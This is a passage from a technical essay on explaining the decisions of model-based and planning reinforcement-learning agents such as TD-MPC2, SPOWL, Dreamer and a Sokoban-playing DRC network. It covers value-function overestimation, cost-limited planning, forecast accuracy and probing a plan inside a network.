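score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃),

where z₃ is the predicted latent state after three actions, a₃ is the policy's suggestion for that state, and γ is the discount.

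Because of step 6, the robot may take an action that isn't part of any sequence the planner has scored. If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, their average runs into it. Further rounds tend to correct this because sequences near the average score badly, but the planner doesn't score the final average before the robot acts on it. An accurate display would roll out the final plan in the model rather than show the best candidate.

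It would also need some way to draw the predicted states, and TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Its training compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of the observation that followed, which MuZero's does not, so a probe trained on real observations has a better chance of working on imagined states than it would in MuZero. Adding a decoder may reduce performance. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, added one to a controller derived from TD-MPC2, and its reward fell significantly. MuZero lost little playing strength when Guei and colleagues gave it a decoder.

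### What the value function contributes

In the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, an episode lasts 500 control steps. A three-step rollout covers 0.6% of it, and the value function estimates the reward from all later steps. Suppose that the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and that the discount factor γ is 0.99, the setting for this suite. The total discounted reward is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The three predicted rewards contribute 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, and the value function contributes the other 97.03. Under constant reward, the value function's share of the total is γ³. Hansen and colleagues set γ between 0.95 and 0.995 depending on the length of the task, which gives shares from 86% to 98.5%.

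A term can make up a large share of a plan's score and still have little influence on which plan is chosen. If all candidates ended in equally valuable states, for example, the three predicted rewards alone would determine the choice. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted rewards of two plans can differ by at most 2.97, and a difference of 3.1 in the value of their end states outweighs that. An error of about 3% in one value estimate can therefore outweigh all the predicted rewards in the rollout.

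The rollout still matters because it determines which end state the value function evaluates. But an explanation that shows three predicted steps leaves out most of the reason the controller preferred them. An engineer can measure how much by scoring the same candidates again with a constant in place of the value function. If the controller then chooses a different action, the predicted rewards alone did not produce the original choice.

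### A value function for a policy that does not act

TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead, then uses a value function to estimate the reward that would follow if the policy prior chose every later action. In practice, the planner chooses again at each step, so even a perfect value function would estimate the reward for a robot that stops planning after three steps.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that the value function is also far from perfect. They let the policy act alone for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted reward it earned, and compared this average with the value function's estimate at the start.

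| Simulated task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, Slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the last row, the estimate is more than 22 times what the policy earned. The planner usually earns more than the policy, so the estimate overstates the robot's actual results by a smaller factor, though still a large one.

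An agent that acts directly on its value function naturally corrects such errors when it goes to the overrated state and gets less reward than predicted. Planning interferes with this correction. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small map that has two end points, one of which the value function overrates. A planner that looks one step ahead from the left side finds the better reward of 10, so it always goes there and never visits the overrated end point. The error therefore remains, and when the agent later starts from the right side, the wrong estimate leads it to the worse end point.

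If the value function overrated every state by the same amount, the ranking of plans would not change. Planning also reduces the effect of value errors. In the worst-case bounds that Lin and colleagues derive, these errors count about a third as much for a three-step planner with γ = 0.99 as for a policy that follows the value function directly. This helps to explain why TD-MPC2 performs well on many tasks despite its inflated values, although it does not perform well on the hardest humanoid tasks.

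Their remedy changes only how the policy learns. Besides seeking high values, the policy now gets credit for actions that the planner considered likely when it visited the same state:

maximise Q(s, a) + β log μ(a | s),

plus a term that keeps the policy varied. Here μ is the planner's stored distribution over actions and β is the weight on staying close to it. The policy then stays near actions that the robot has tried, so the value function has real data about them. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled the average score on a set of 14 humanoid tasks, though the gain on seven dog and simpler humanoid tasks was slight. A version whose policy only imitated the planner and ignored the values did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it, so most of the benefit seems to come from caution.

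A later comparison in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) shows how much this hidden part of the agent matters. On humanoid running, TD-MPC2 averaged 196 points and the version with the remedy averaged 852. Both search in the same way, with the same kind of model. The remedy modifies the policy's training, which no display of rollouts would reveal. It also changes the data that the robot collects, so the two learned models are not identical.

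Boyalakuntla and colleagues then lowered a plan's score when the five value networks disagreed about its end state. Together with two changes to training, this raised the average from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on hurdles, with large differences between runs. On running, the average fell from 852 to 658. They treat disagreement as a rough sign of uncertainty rather than a measured error, which is right because five networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. Showing the disagreement beside a plan would still be useful and take little computation.

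### Scoring plans by predicted states alone

Designers could instead remove the value function and score each plan only by the states it is predicted to reach. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tests controllers of this kind on 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. The researchers froze five existing vision networks and trained a dynamics network on top of each. The planner receives an image of the finished task and gives the best score to the action sequence whose predicted latent states come closest to the encoding of that image. It refines 100 candidates over three rounds.

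With the best vision network and rollouts of five steps, the planner completed the task in 23% of episodes when it received only the first observation and relied on its own predictions after that. Even when it observed the real outcome and replanned after every step, it succeeded in only 30%.

Replanning corrects the robot's estimate of where it is but does not lengthen the plan. An expert needs 16 to 53 steps for these tasks, so a five-step rollout ends far from the goal. At that distance, closeness to the goal is a poor measure of progress, because a gripper may first have to move away from the final position to grasp an object. In a separate test on closing a drawer, with a target 20 steps away, five-step rollouts ranked the expert's actions below about three quarters of random sequences, while 20-step rollouts ranked them above all the random sequences.

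A better model would not have helped much. A dynamics network 81 times larger predicted more accurately but did not let the planner look any further ahead. Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors, and measured the true distance to the target. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps ahead to twenty. In the failed episodes, an explanation could have shown a correct prediction for every option and still justified a bad choice. MuZero, by contrast, often predicted impossible boards but still chose good moves.

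Two changes did help. Rollouts of 30 steps with replanning raised success to 52%, or to 47% when the planner used fewer candidates to keep the amount of computation the same. Intermediate targets five steps ahead, which the researchers took from an expert's solution of the same episode, raised success to 76%.

Alrasheed and colleagues did not test TD-MPC2, and their results do not directly apply to it. TD-MPC2's value function is meant to measure progress towards the goal rather than closeness to it, which is what makes a short rollout useful. This leaves designers with a trade-off, because the value function is also the part of the score that nobody can inspect step by step.

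### When a policy proposes and the model ranks

The same study also paired the model with π₀, a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. At each control step, π₀ generates eight action sequences. The model predicts five steps of each, and the robot starts executing the one predicted to come closest to the next intermediate target. The success rate rose from 65% with the policy alone to 77%, and it did not fall on any task.

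The component that explains the action depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. If someone asks why the robot chose this proposal over the other seven, the reason is the model's predictions together with the target. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this by replacing the dynamics network with an untrained one while keeping the proposals, targets and scoring rule the same. Success dropped below that of the policy alone.

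When the robot doesn't do something else entirely, the reason is that the policy never proposed it, and the model can only rank the eight proposals it is given. On tasks with new objects or movements, the policy's proposals were all poor, and success stayed near zero with or without the ranking. A display of eight imagined futures would look just as thorough on these tasks as on a familiar one. TD-MPC2 is less constrained because it scores hundreds of random sequences alongside its 24 policy suggestions.

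The policy therefore mainly explains the general kind of movement, and the model explains which of the eight proposals is selected. When the proposals are nearly identical, that selection explains very little about the robot's movement. The targets also came from expert demonstrations, so part of the reason for each action lies outside both networks.

### Planning under a limit on predicted cost

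So far the planners have only pursued reward. The controller that Latyshev and colleagues built on TD-MPC2, which they call SPOWL, also learns to predict *costs*, numbers that the simulator gives out for safety violations. The basic idea is to choose the sequence with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³Q_c(z₃, a₃) ≤ d,

where c is the predicted cost of a step, Q_c estimates all later costs, γ is now the discount on costs, and d is the limit. This gives a clear contrastive explanation: the planner rejected the faster route because its predicted cost was above the limit.

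Choosing d was difficult. Latyshev and colleagues first left out Q_c, so that only the three predicted steps counted, and the planner detected some hazards too late. A limit of 1 per three-step plan also allows about 70 violations in an episode of 200 steps, and much stricter limits greatly reduced the robot's reward. With Q_c included, the limit was too strict early in training. The policy is still unsafe then, so the estimated long-term cost of almost every plan is high. Hardly any plan passes, and the robot learns little until the estimates fall below the limit.

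SPOWL therefore adjusts the limit at every step. It predicts the average reward and average cost of the policy's own sequences, and accepts only plans that are at least as good on both. If none qualifies, it falls back on the policy's sequences. Before the robot moves, SPOWL uses the two value functions to compare the planned action with the policy's action, and carries out the planned one only if it looks no worse on either reward or cost. More than 60% of actions came from plans. For the others, the rollouts can explain at most why the plan was rejected.

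In a task where a simple robot has to reach a series of goals, TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 27.5 per episode with a safety cost of 52.3, while SPOWL earned 26.9 with a cost of 1.5. SPOWL gave up more reward for safety in a button-pressing task, where its cost was 5.4 compared with 103.3 for TD-MPC2, but its reward was 10.0 compared with 33.4. SPOWL can still violate safety constraints early in training, which matters if it is trained on a real machine.

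A moving limit makes the explanation easy to misread. "Within the cost limit" means that the plan is predicted to be no more dangerous than the policy's average behaviour. If the policy's sequences have a predicted cost of 10, a plan with a cost of 9 passes, so the limit does not serve as a safety filter. The display should show the predicted costs of both the plan and the policy's sequences. It should also separate the costs predicted for the next three steps from the estimate Q_c, which comes without a prediction that the reader can inspect.

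### When to trust a plan from an imperfect model

SPOWL accepts a plan that looks even slightly better than the policy, however unreliable the prediction. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, work out how much better it has to look. Let J(π) be the reward that a behaviour π really earns on average, and Ĵ(π) the reward that the model predicts. They prove that, for a new behaviour π₁ and a reference behaviour π₀,

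J(π₁) − J(π₀) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀) − ε(π₁) − ε(π₀),

where ε(π) is a bound on how wrong the model can be about π. As with the rollout bound derived earlier, the predicted gap has to exceed the combined error. With a predicted gap of 2 points and bounds of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the new plan is better by at least 0.8.

The bound ε(π) sums two terms over all steps. The first is the error in the predicted reward, and the second is the error in the predicted next state multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted values at that step. The bound averages these errors over the states that π actually reaches, whereas the earlier bound used the worst error anywhere, so ε(π) can be much tighter. A good overall accuracy score can't replace this bound, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly tied actions.

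The inequality compares two complete behaviours, but a robot using model predictive control replans before it finishes the behaviour it has just evaluated. Suppose that a robot earns 10 points for reaching a shelf one step away, and plans three steps ahead without discounting. "Go now" and "wait one step, then go" both earn 10 points. If the planner breaks ties in favour of waiting, the robot waits, replans, finds the same tie and waits again. It completes none of the plans it displays, even though each one is feasible and accurately predicted.

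Zhu and colleagues solve this by having the planner compare two options at every state: taking the new action once and then following the reference policy, or following the reference policy from the start. The robot takes the new action only if the first option is better by more than the possible error. Otherwise it follows the reference policy. In the example, with "go now" as the reference, waiting has no advantage, so the robot goes.

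They prove that this rule never does worse on average than the reference policy. The total difference between the two is the sum of the true advantages of the robot's actions at the states it actually reaches. Each advantage is zero where the robot follows the reference and positive where a new action has passed the test, so the sum cannot be negative. The proof works "without assuming that a short imagined plan will actually be followed". The imagined continuation is a fixed standard for judging the next action, so a passenger would be wrong to read it as a forecast of what the robot will do.

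SPOWL's second check has nearly this form, since its value functions estimate what happens if the robot takes an action and then follows the policy, but it lacks the allowance for error. To add one, engineers would need a valid bound on the value function's error at every state the robot might reach. The overestimates that Lin and colleagues measured suggest that such a bound would often be too large for any action to pass the check. The number of tests needed to certify an improvement also grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so an improvement half as large needs about four times as many tests.

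The rule worked in artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, where Zhu and colleagues could check it exactly. Over 11,520 decisions, it reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. They also tested a calibrated version on language models that call software tools, but not on robots.

The other main theorem concerns failures, and it limits what anyone can learn from a planner's records. For example, suppose a robot has three corridors, A, B and C, and a charging station is worth 10 points. Its planner examines only A and B. Its model predicts that all three corridors are dead ends, so A and B tie. The planner picks A, which really is a dead end, and the robot earns nothing however often it tries.

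If B leads to the station, the model is at fault, because the planner would have chosen B with a correct model. If only C leads there, the planner is at fault, because it would have missed C even with a correct model. The records are identical in both cases, and the model's prediction for A was right every time. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can reliably tell from such records which case holds, even with full knowledge of the planner and the model. In the worst case, any estimate of the planner's share of the 10 lost points will be off by at least 5 points on average. To find out, an investigator has to send the robot down corridor B.

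## Dreamer: explaining a policy by the futures it imagines

Dreamer is a family of agents that use their learned model's predictions only in training, as imagined experience from which a policy learns, whereas the robot controllers above run their model before every action. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that DreamerV2 reached human level on Atari games and that DreamerV3 learned in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. Another version, DayDreamer, learned on a real robot. An engineer can decode Dreamer's imagined futures into pictures, and several groups have proposed showing these to people as explanations.

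### Learning from imagined experience

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. One part, h, is a memory of what has happened so far, and the other, z, describes the present moment. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, set out the networks that produce them:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

The sequence network f updates the memory h after each action a. The encoder q computes z from h and the new image x. The dynamics predictor p predicts z from h alone and is trained to match the encoder's output, so the model can continue without images. Three more networks use h and z to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues.

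The policy then learns inside this model:

1. Training starts from a latent state that comes from recorded experience.
2. The policy picks an action.
3. The sequence network updates the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies the next z, and the reward network predicts the reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a short stretch, and a value function estimates the reward that would follow.
5. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a better total than the value function expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one.

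When the agent acts in the real environment, it updates its memory, encodes the new image and uses the policy to choose an action, without comparing imagined futures. It still needs the sequence network and the encoder, because the policy takes their output as input. But an engineer could delete the dynamics predictor, the decoder and the reward network after training, and the agent would act exactly as before.

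### A forecast of what the policy will do

Suppose the braking car from the first section has a policy of this kind. To build a display, an engineer starts from the car's current latent state, alternates between the policy and the model as in training, and decodes the result into pictures. Even if the pictures are accurate, they don't cause the car to brake, because the policy never receives them as input.

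Similar predictions may still have shaped the policy. Perhaps it learned to brake late because the model predicted a dry road throughout training. To check, the engineer would have to correct the model, retrain the policy and see whether the new policy swerves. That would give a causal explanation, but only of how the policy came about, and each question would require a separate training run.

Dreamer's rollout has one advantage over the plans of a controller like TD-MPC2, which may drop the plan it displayed. The rollout comes from the same policy that will choose the later actions, so if the model is right, the agent will do what the pictures show, apart from any randomness in its choices. A match on the first action is no evidence that the model is right, because the policy computes that action from the same latent state in the rollout and in the real run. The forecast depends on an imagined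 state only from the second action on.

Wenninghoff, in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations*, proposed a display of this kind and built a prototype on DreamerV3. The prototype rolls the policy forward until the model predicts that the agent has reached its goal. He wanted developers to be able to tell an agent that pursues a goal from one that merely reacts until it comes across a situation it can handle. The pictures can hardly distinguish the two, because a purely reactive policy that reliably reaches the goal would produce the same ones.

 

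Wenninghoff also reports that the decoded images are small and blurry, and that the imagined world does not persist. If the agent imagines walking in a circle, the place it returns to may no longer match the place it left, which would spoil a forecast for a maze or a car's route.

### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The resulting agent, Dreamer 4, has two billion parameters and learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game. The model first learned to predict video from past frames and actions. The designers then added a policy that imitated the human players and a network that predicted rewards. Finally, they froze the transformer and improved the policy on imagined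 rollouts.

The test was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Across 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings.

Imagined rewards only partly explain the policy's actions, because the policy starts by imitating human players and the last phase penalises it for straying from what it imitated. It may chop down a tree just because human players did. An engineer could check this by giving the same situation to the policy from before the last phase. If that policy also chops down the tree, imagination training was not needed to produce the action.

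The last phase also discards information that would be useful in a contrastive explanation. Earlier versions of Dreamer considered how much better or worse than expected an imagined action turned out. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the difference, so an action that beats expectations by 0.01 is reinforced as strongly as one that beats them by 10. A high action probability in the finished policy therefore doesn't mean that the model predicted a large advantage.

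The rollouts are also more trustworthy because the part of the transformer that predicts video has no access to the agent's task, so the task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the model could learn that recordings labelled "find a diamond" tend to end with a diamond, and predict one regardless of what the agent did.

People can also control the actions inside the model themselves. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks there, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model. A user who wonders why the agent didn't do something else can therefore try the alternative and watch what the model predicts. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, less than 1% of a typical diamond hunt, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

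### How accurate the forecasts are

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and a third model on three simple simulated tasks. They gave each model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, had it predict the latent states, and compared its predictions with encodings of the real observations. They scored the predictions using R², which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

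On CartPole, which lasts 500 steps, a version of DreamerV3 that received exact positions and speeds scored 95% after 10 steps and 82% after 30. A version that learned from images scored 64% after 10 steps. As with MuZero, controllers with such inaccurate rollouts could still solve the task.

Speed was part of the problem. Probes recovered positions well from the latent states of the image-based models, but speeds much less accurately. A single decoded picture doesn't show speed. In the car, the first pictures could show every object in the right place while the latent state already contained the wrong speed. A passenger would notice the error only when the car failed to stop where the display had shown.

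These recordings used random actions to cover many situations. Forecasts of the agent's usual behaviour may be more accurate, as He and colleagues found for MuZero.

One might train several dynamics predictors and show a warning when they disagree. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this on Dreamer's recurrent model. Disagreement reflected uncertainty about individual steps, but not reliably the error that accumulates over a long rollout. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that a long forecast is accurate.

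In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) turn the forecast into text instead of pictures. During training, a rule-based program with access to the simulator describes what the agent did, and a translation network learns to produce the same description from the latent states. Before acting, the agent imagines 16 steps, the length Dreamer uses in training, and the network describes them. Barker and Leonetti then carry out each plan and compare the network's forecast with the program's description of what happened.

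The two texts agreed closely in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and somewhat less consistently in a simulated kitchen. Both environments were deterministic, and each Crafter agent always saw the same map. The score measures overlapping words and phrases, so a forecast can get one important word wrong and still score well. For example, a household robot's "put the knife in the drawer" and "put the knife in the cot" differ by only one word. When the texts differ, the comparison can't show whether the model predicted the wrong future or the network mistranslated a correct one.

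### Finding the source of a failure

A wrong forecast can still help an engineer find the cause of a failure. *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation* (Wenninghoff and Schwammberger, 2025) compares the states, actions, rewards and values in imagined and observed trajectories step by step. The paper demonstrates the method on several goal-oriented tasks, tracing failures to the world model, the reward prediction or the value estimate.

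Suppose a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel. If the model predicted an open door and the robot found it locked, the model was wrong. If the robot reached the predicted place but did not get the predicted reward, the reward network was wrong. If the states and rewards matched but the value function had predicted a large later reward that never came, the value estimate was probably wrong. Finally, the policy may have learned badly from accurate predictions, in which case the robot failed just as the model predicted.

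A mismatch also doesn't necessarily cause the failure. Li, Lee and colleagues show this in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* with an agent that plays the Atari game Pong. It scored 21 in a normal simulator, which stood in for the world model, and 15 in a "real" version that blacked out the screen at 15 steps. A stepwise comparison would flag all 15 blackouts. Li and colleagues replayed the episode with normal behaviour restored at different combinations of steps, and gave each step credit for its effect on the final score. Only two blackouts had caused the lower score, and their effect appeared more than 50 steps later.

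Their method finds such steps efficiently by testing long blocks of steps, discarding those that make no difference and dividing the rest. It narrowed an episode of about 1,750 steps to the two responsible ones in 11 rounds. However, it has to rerun the episode under altered conditions, which is rarely possible after an accident on a real road. Wenninghoff and Schwammberger's comparison needs less, but any difference it finds is only a candidate cause.

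### How the world would have had to be

Singh and colleagues instead try to explain why the agent didn't choose the action a user wanted, since the user may already know what would have followed from it. They add a *reverse world model* to DreamerV3. This model takes an action and its result and generates the state that came before. They train it on the same recorded experience in reverse order. The generated picture is meant to show how the world would have had to look for the agent to prefer the user's action.

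The researchers tested the pictures in an online study with 70 participants. They had deliberately made each agent brittle by training it in one unchanging kitchen, and then altered the kitchen. Participants watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, with a fictional recipe that could include lava. Everyone also saw four snapshots, and the 37 people in the explanation group saw a generated picture beside each one. The other 33 were the control group. Participants then identified what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a one-in-16 chance of being right.

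| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The explanation group also reported greater satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. The pictures clearly helped people with this task. They helped least in absolute terms when the agent failed because of an object it didn't need, which is where common sense is least useful. Only 10 of the 37 participants identified that cause. The increase in trust is not obviously good, since every agent the participants watched had failed.

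The study doesn't show that the pictures explain the policy. Each agent had been trained in only one kitchen, so a picture of what it "expected" would largely be a picture of that kitchen, and participants could find the change by comparing the picture with the altered kitchen. A screenshot of the original kitchen might have worked just as well. The results can't rule this out because the control group received no alternative explanation.

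There is also a gap between what the reverse model learns and what its pictures are meant to show. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier state s, given the action a and the next state s′, is

P(s | s′, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · P(a | s) · P(s).

The three factors are how likely the action was to lead from s to s′, how often the agent took that action in s, and how often the agent was in s. Only the second concerns the agent's preference, and the recorded experience includes actions by earlier versions of the policy.

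Suppose two kitchen layouts could have led to the same result. The agent uses the stove 90% of the time in layout X and only 10% of the time in layout Y, but Y appears 20 times as often in the recordings. The weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for X and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for Y. The reverse model should therefore give Y a probability of 69%, even though the agent usually does something else in Y.

Singh and colleagues did not test whether the agent would take the user's preferred action if the simulated kitchen were rearranged to match each generated picture, which would have been a test of causal faithfulness. They suggest that users could learn to control an agent by changing its surroundings, but that depends on the same untested link between the picture and the agent's action.

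### Reading and editing a learned simulator

Pictures show what a decoder can recover from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two other learned simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS divides each screen into 16 coded patches and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next screen by removing noise from an image in stages.

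Zhang trained linear probes to read the ball's position, the paddle's position and the score from the internal activity of two models, IRIS and DIAMOND. In Breakout, the best probes on IRIS reached an R² of 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position, 0.58 for its vertical position and over 0.99 for the paddle and score. The results for DIAMOND were similar. In Pong, the probes on both models reached at least 0.95 for the ball.

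The near-perfect probe results are the least informative. In Breakout, a probe on the raw pixels also reached over 0.99 for the paddle and the game score, so those results can be obtained without the model. The pixel probe failed completely on the ball, so the models had made the ball's position easier to read.

To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang shifted its internal activity in Breakout along the direction the probe had found for each variable. Larger shifts changed the predicted next patches more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

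That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A larger edit in almost any direction is likely to disturb a network more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also captures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the way the edit should have moved it.

The effects on the ball were also small. At a shift of 40 units, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most the square root of half the divergence, so on average the edit changed the probability of any predicted outcome by no more than about 3 percentage points for the ball and 13 for the paddle.

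Even a successful edit of this kind would explain only the simulator's predictions. To show that an agent moves its paddle left because the ball is on the left, an experimenter would have to shift the ball's encoded position in the policy's input state, change nothing else, and check whether the paddle moves accordingly.

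## A Sokoban player whose plan was found inside its network

The DRC agent plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Unlike MuZero, TD-MPC2 and Dreamer, it contains no learned model. It is *model-free*, meaning that its training rewards good results and never compares a predicted next state with the real one. Researchers nevertheless found a plan in its internal activity, replaced it with a different one, and saw the agent carry out the new plan.

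In Sokoban, the player moves around an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets, and must get every box onto a target. Moving into a box pushes it one square. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The whole board is visible and nothing happens by chance.

### A memory laid out like the board

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, called DRC for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a network layer with a memory arranged as a grid. The version that later studies examined most closely has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square's numbers, a layer combines them with those of the neighbouring squares, the current board and the output of the layer below, using the same weights for every square. Before each move,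 the agent runs through the three layers in order three times, and each pass is called a *tick*. The memory carries over to the next move, so the agent can continue a computation it began earlier.

Guez and colleagues used the agent's behaviour to argue that it plans. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. It also learned well from small sets of levels, and solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. We would expect this behaviour from a planner, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also produce it.

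Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent that had trained for 250 million transitions (single moves and their results) and solved 97.3% of new levels. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

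### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan in terms of single squares. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. In both cases, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so a successful probe predicts behaviour instead of describing the board.

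The smallest probes use only the 32 numbers stored for the square being probed. For each possible answer k, the probe has 32 weights, w_k, and computes the score w_k · g, where g is the list of stored numbers. It then picks the answer with the highest score. With 160 weights in total, the probe is far too simple to find a route by itself. The training data came from 3,000 episodes (106,600 transitions) and the test data from 1,000 episodes on other levels (25,700 transitions).

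The researchers scored each probe by its F1 score, averaged over the five possible answers, because accuracy would be misleading when the correct answer for most squares is "never". For the answer "left", for example, F1 combines the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct with the share of true "left" squares that it labels "left". If "never" is correct for 60 of the 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is 94% accurate but has an average F1 of only 0.19.

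For comparison, baseline probes received the board itself in place of the network's activity. The ranges in the table cover the three layers.

| What the probe predicts | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, 3×3 squares | Board, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction of entry | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Direction of the box push | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

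The one-square baseline is easy to beat because its input is a single square, while the network's numbers for that square also depend on the rest of the board. But adding the neighbouring squares to the input helps the baseline much more than it helps the network probes, which suggests that the network stores most of the answer at the square itself. If we draw each answer as an arrow on its square, the arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, although some paths have gaps or wrong turns.

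The same method also ruled out the possibility that the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Probes with 10,240 weights, which read a layer's entire memory, predicted such lists only slightly better than was possible from the board alone. The plan is more like a map with arrows, and the map doesn't always show which path the agent will follow first.

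### Watching the plan change

The agent computes in ticks, so Bush and colleagues could decode its plan after each one. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box. A few ticks later, the decoded plan took a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, the agent first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

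These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent revises a plan well. In a more systematic test, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. Over the 15 ticks in those steps, the decoded arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did, as they should if it was still working on its plan.

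The agent also needed more time when the search was longer. In one set of levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a DRC agent often pauses of its own accord before acting, which an observer might take for indecision, and that its plan changes faster during the pause.

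When the experimenters added a wall across the agent's planned route, it found another route. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it sometimes kept the old plan, so a decoded plan can be out of date even though the agent sees the whole board.

### Writing a different plan into the network

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan to find out whether the agent uses it. To mark a square as "never", they added the probe's weights for that answer to the square's stored numbers:

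g′ = g + w_never

Suppose a square has only two stored numbers, (1.5, 0.5), and a probe has weights (2, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "never". The scores are 3 and 1, so the probe outputs "left". The edit changes the numbers to (1.5, 2.5) and the scores to 3 and 5, so the probe now outputs "never". The edit was designed to produce this output, so the output proves nothing, and the evidence has to come from what the agent does next.

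The researchers tested this in levels with two solutions. The agent had a short and a long route for walking to the boxes in one kind of level, and for pushing a box to its target in the other. Without edits, it chose the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on the squares of the short route at every step. They also wrote a direction on the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had passed it. They designed 25 levels of each kind and made 200 by rotating and reflecting them. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

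| Layer edited | Agent walks the long path: probe vectors | Random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These are averages over five trained probes and five random ones. The random results for walking varied widely. In layer 3 they had an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one of the five must have diverted the agent in more than two thirds of the levels. A strong disturbance on the short path is therefore sometimes enough to send the agent the other way, whatever it encodes. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing, because random edits there hardly ever worked.

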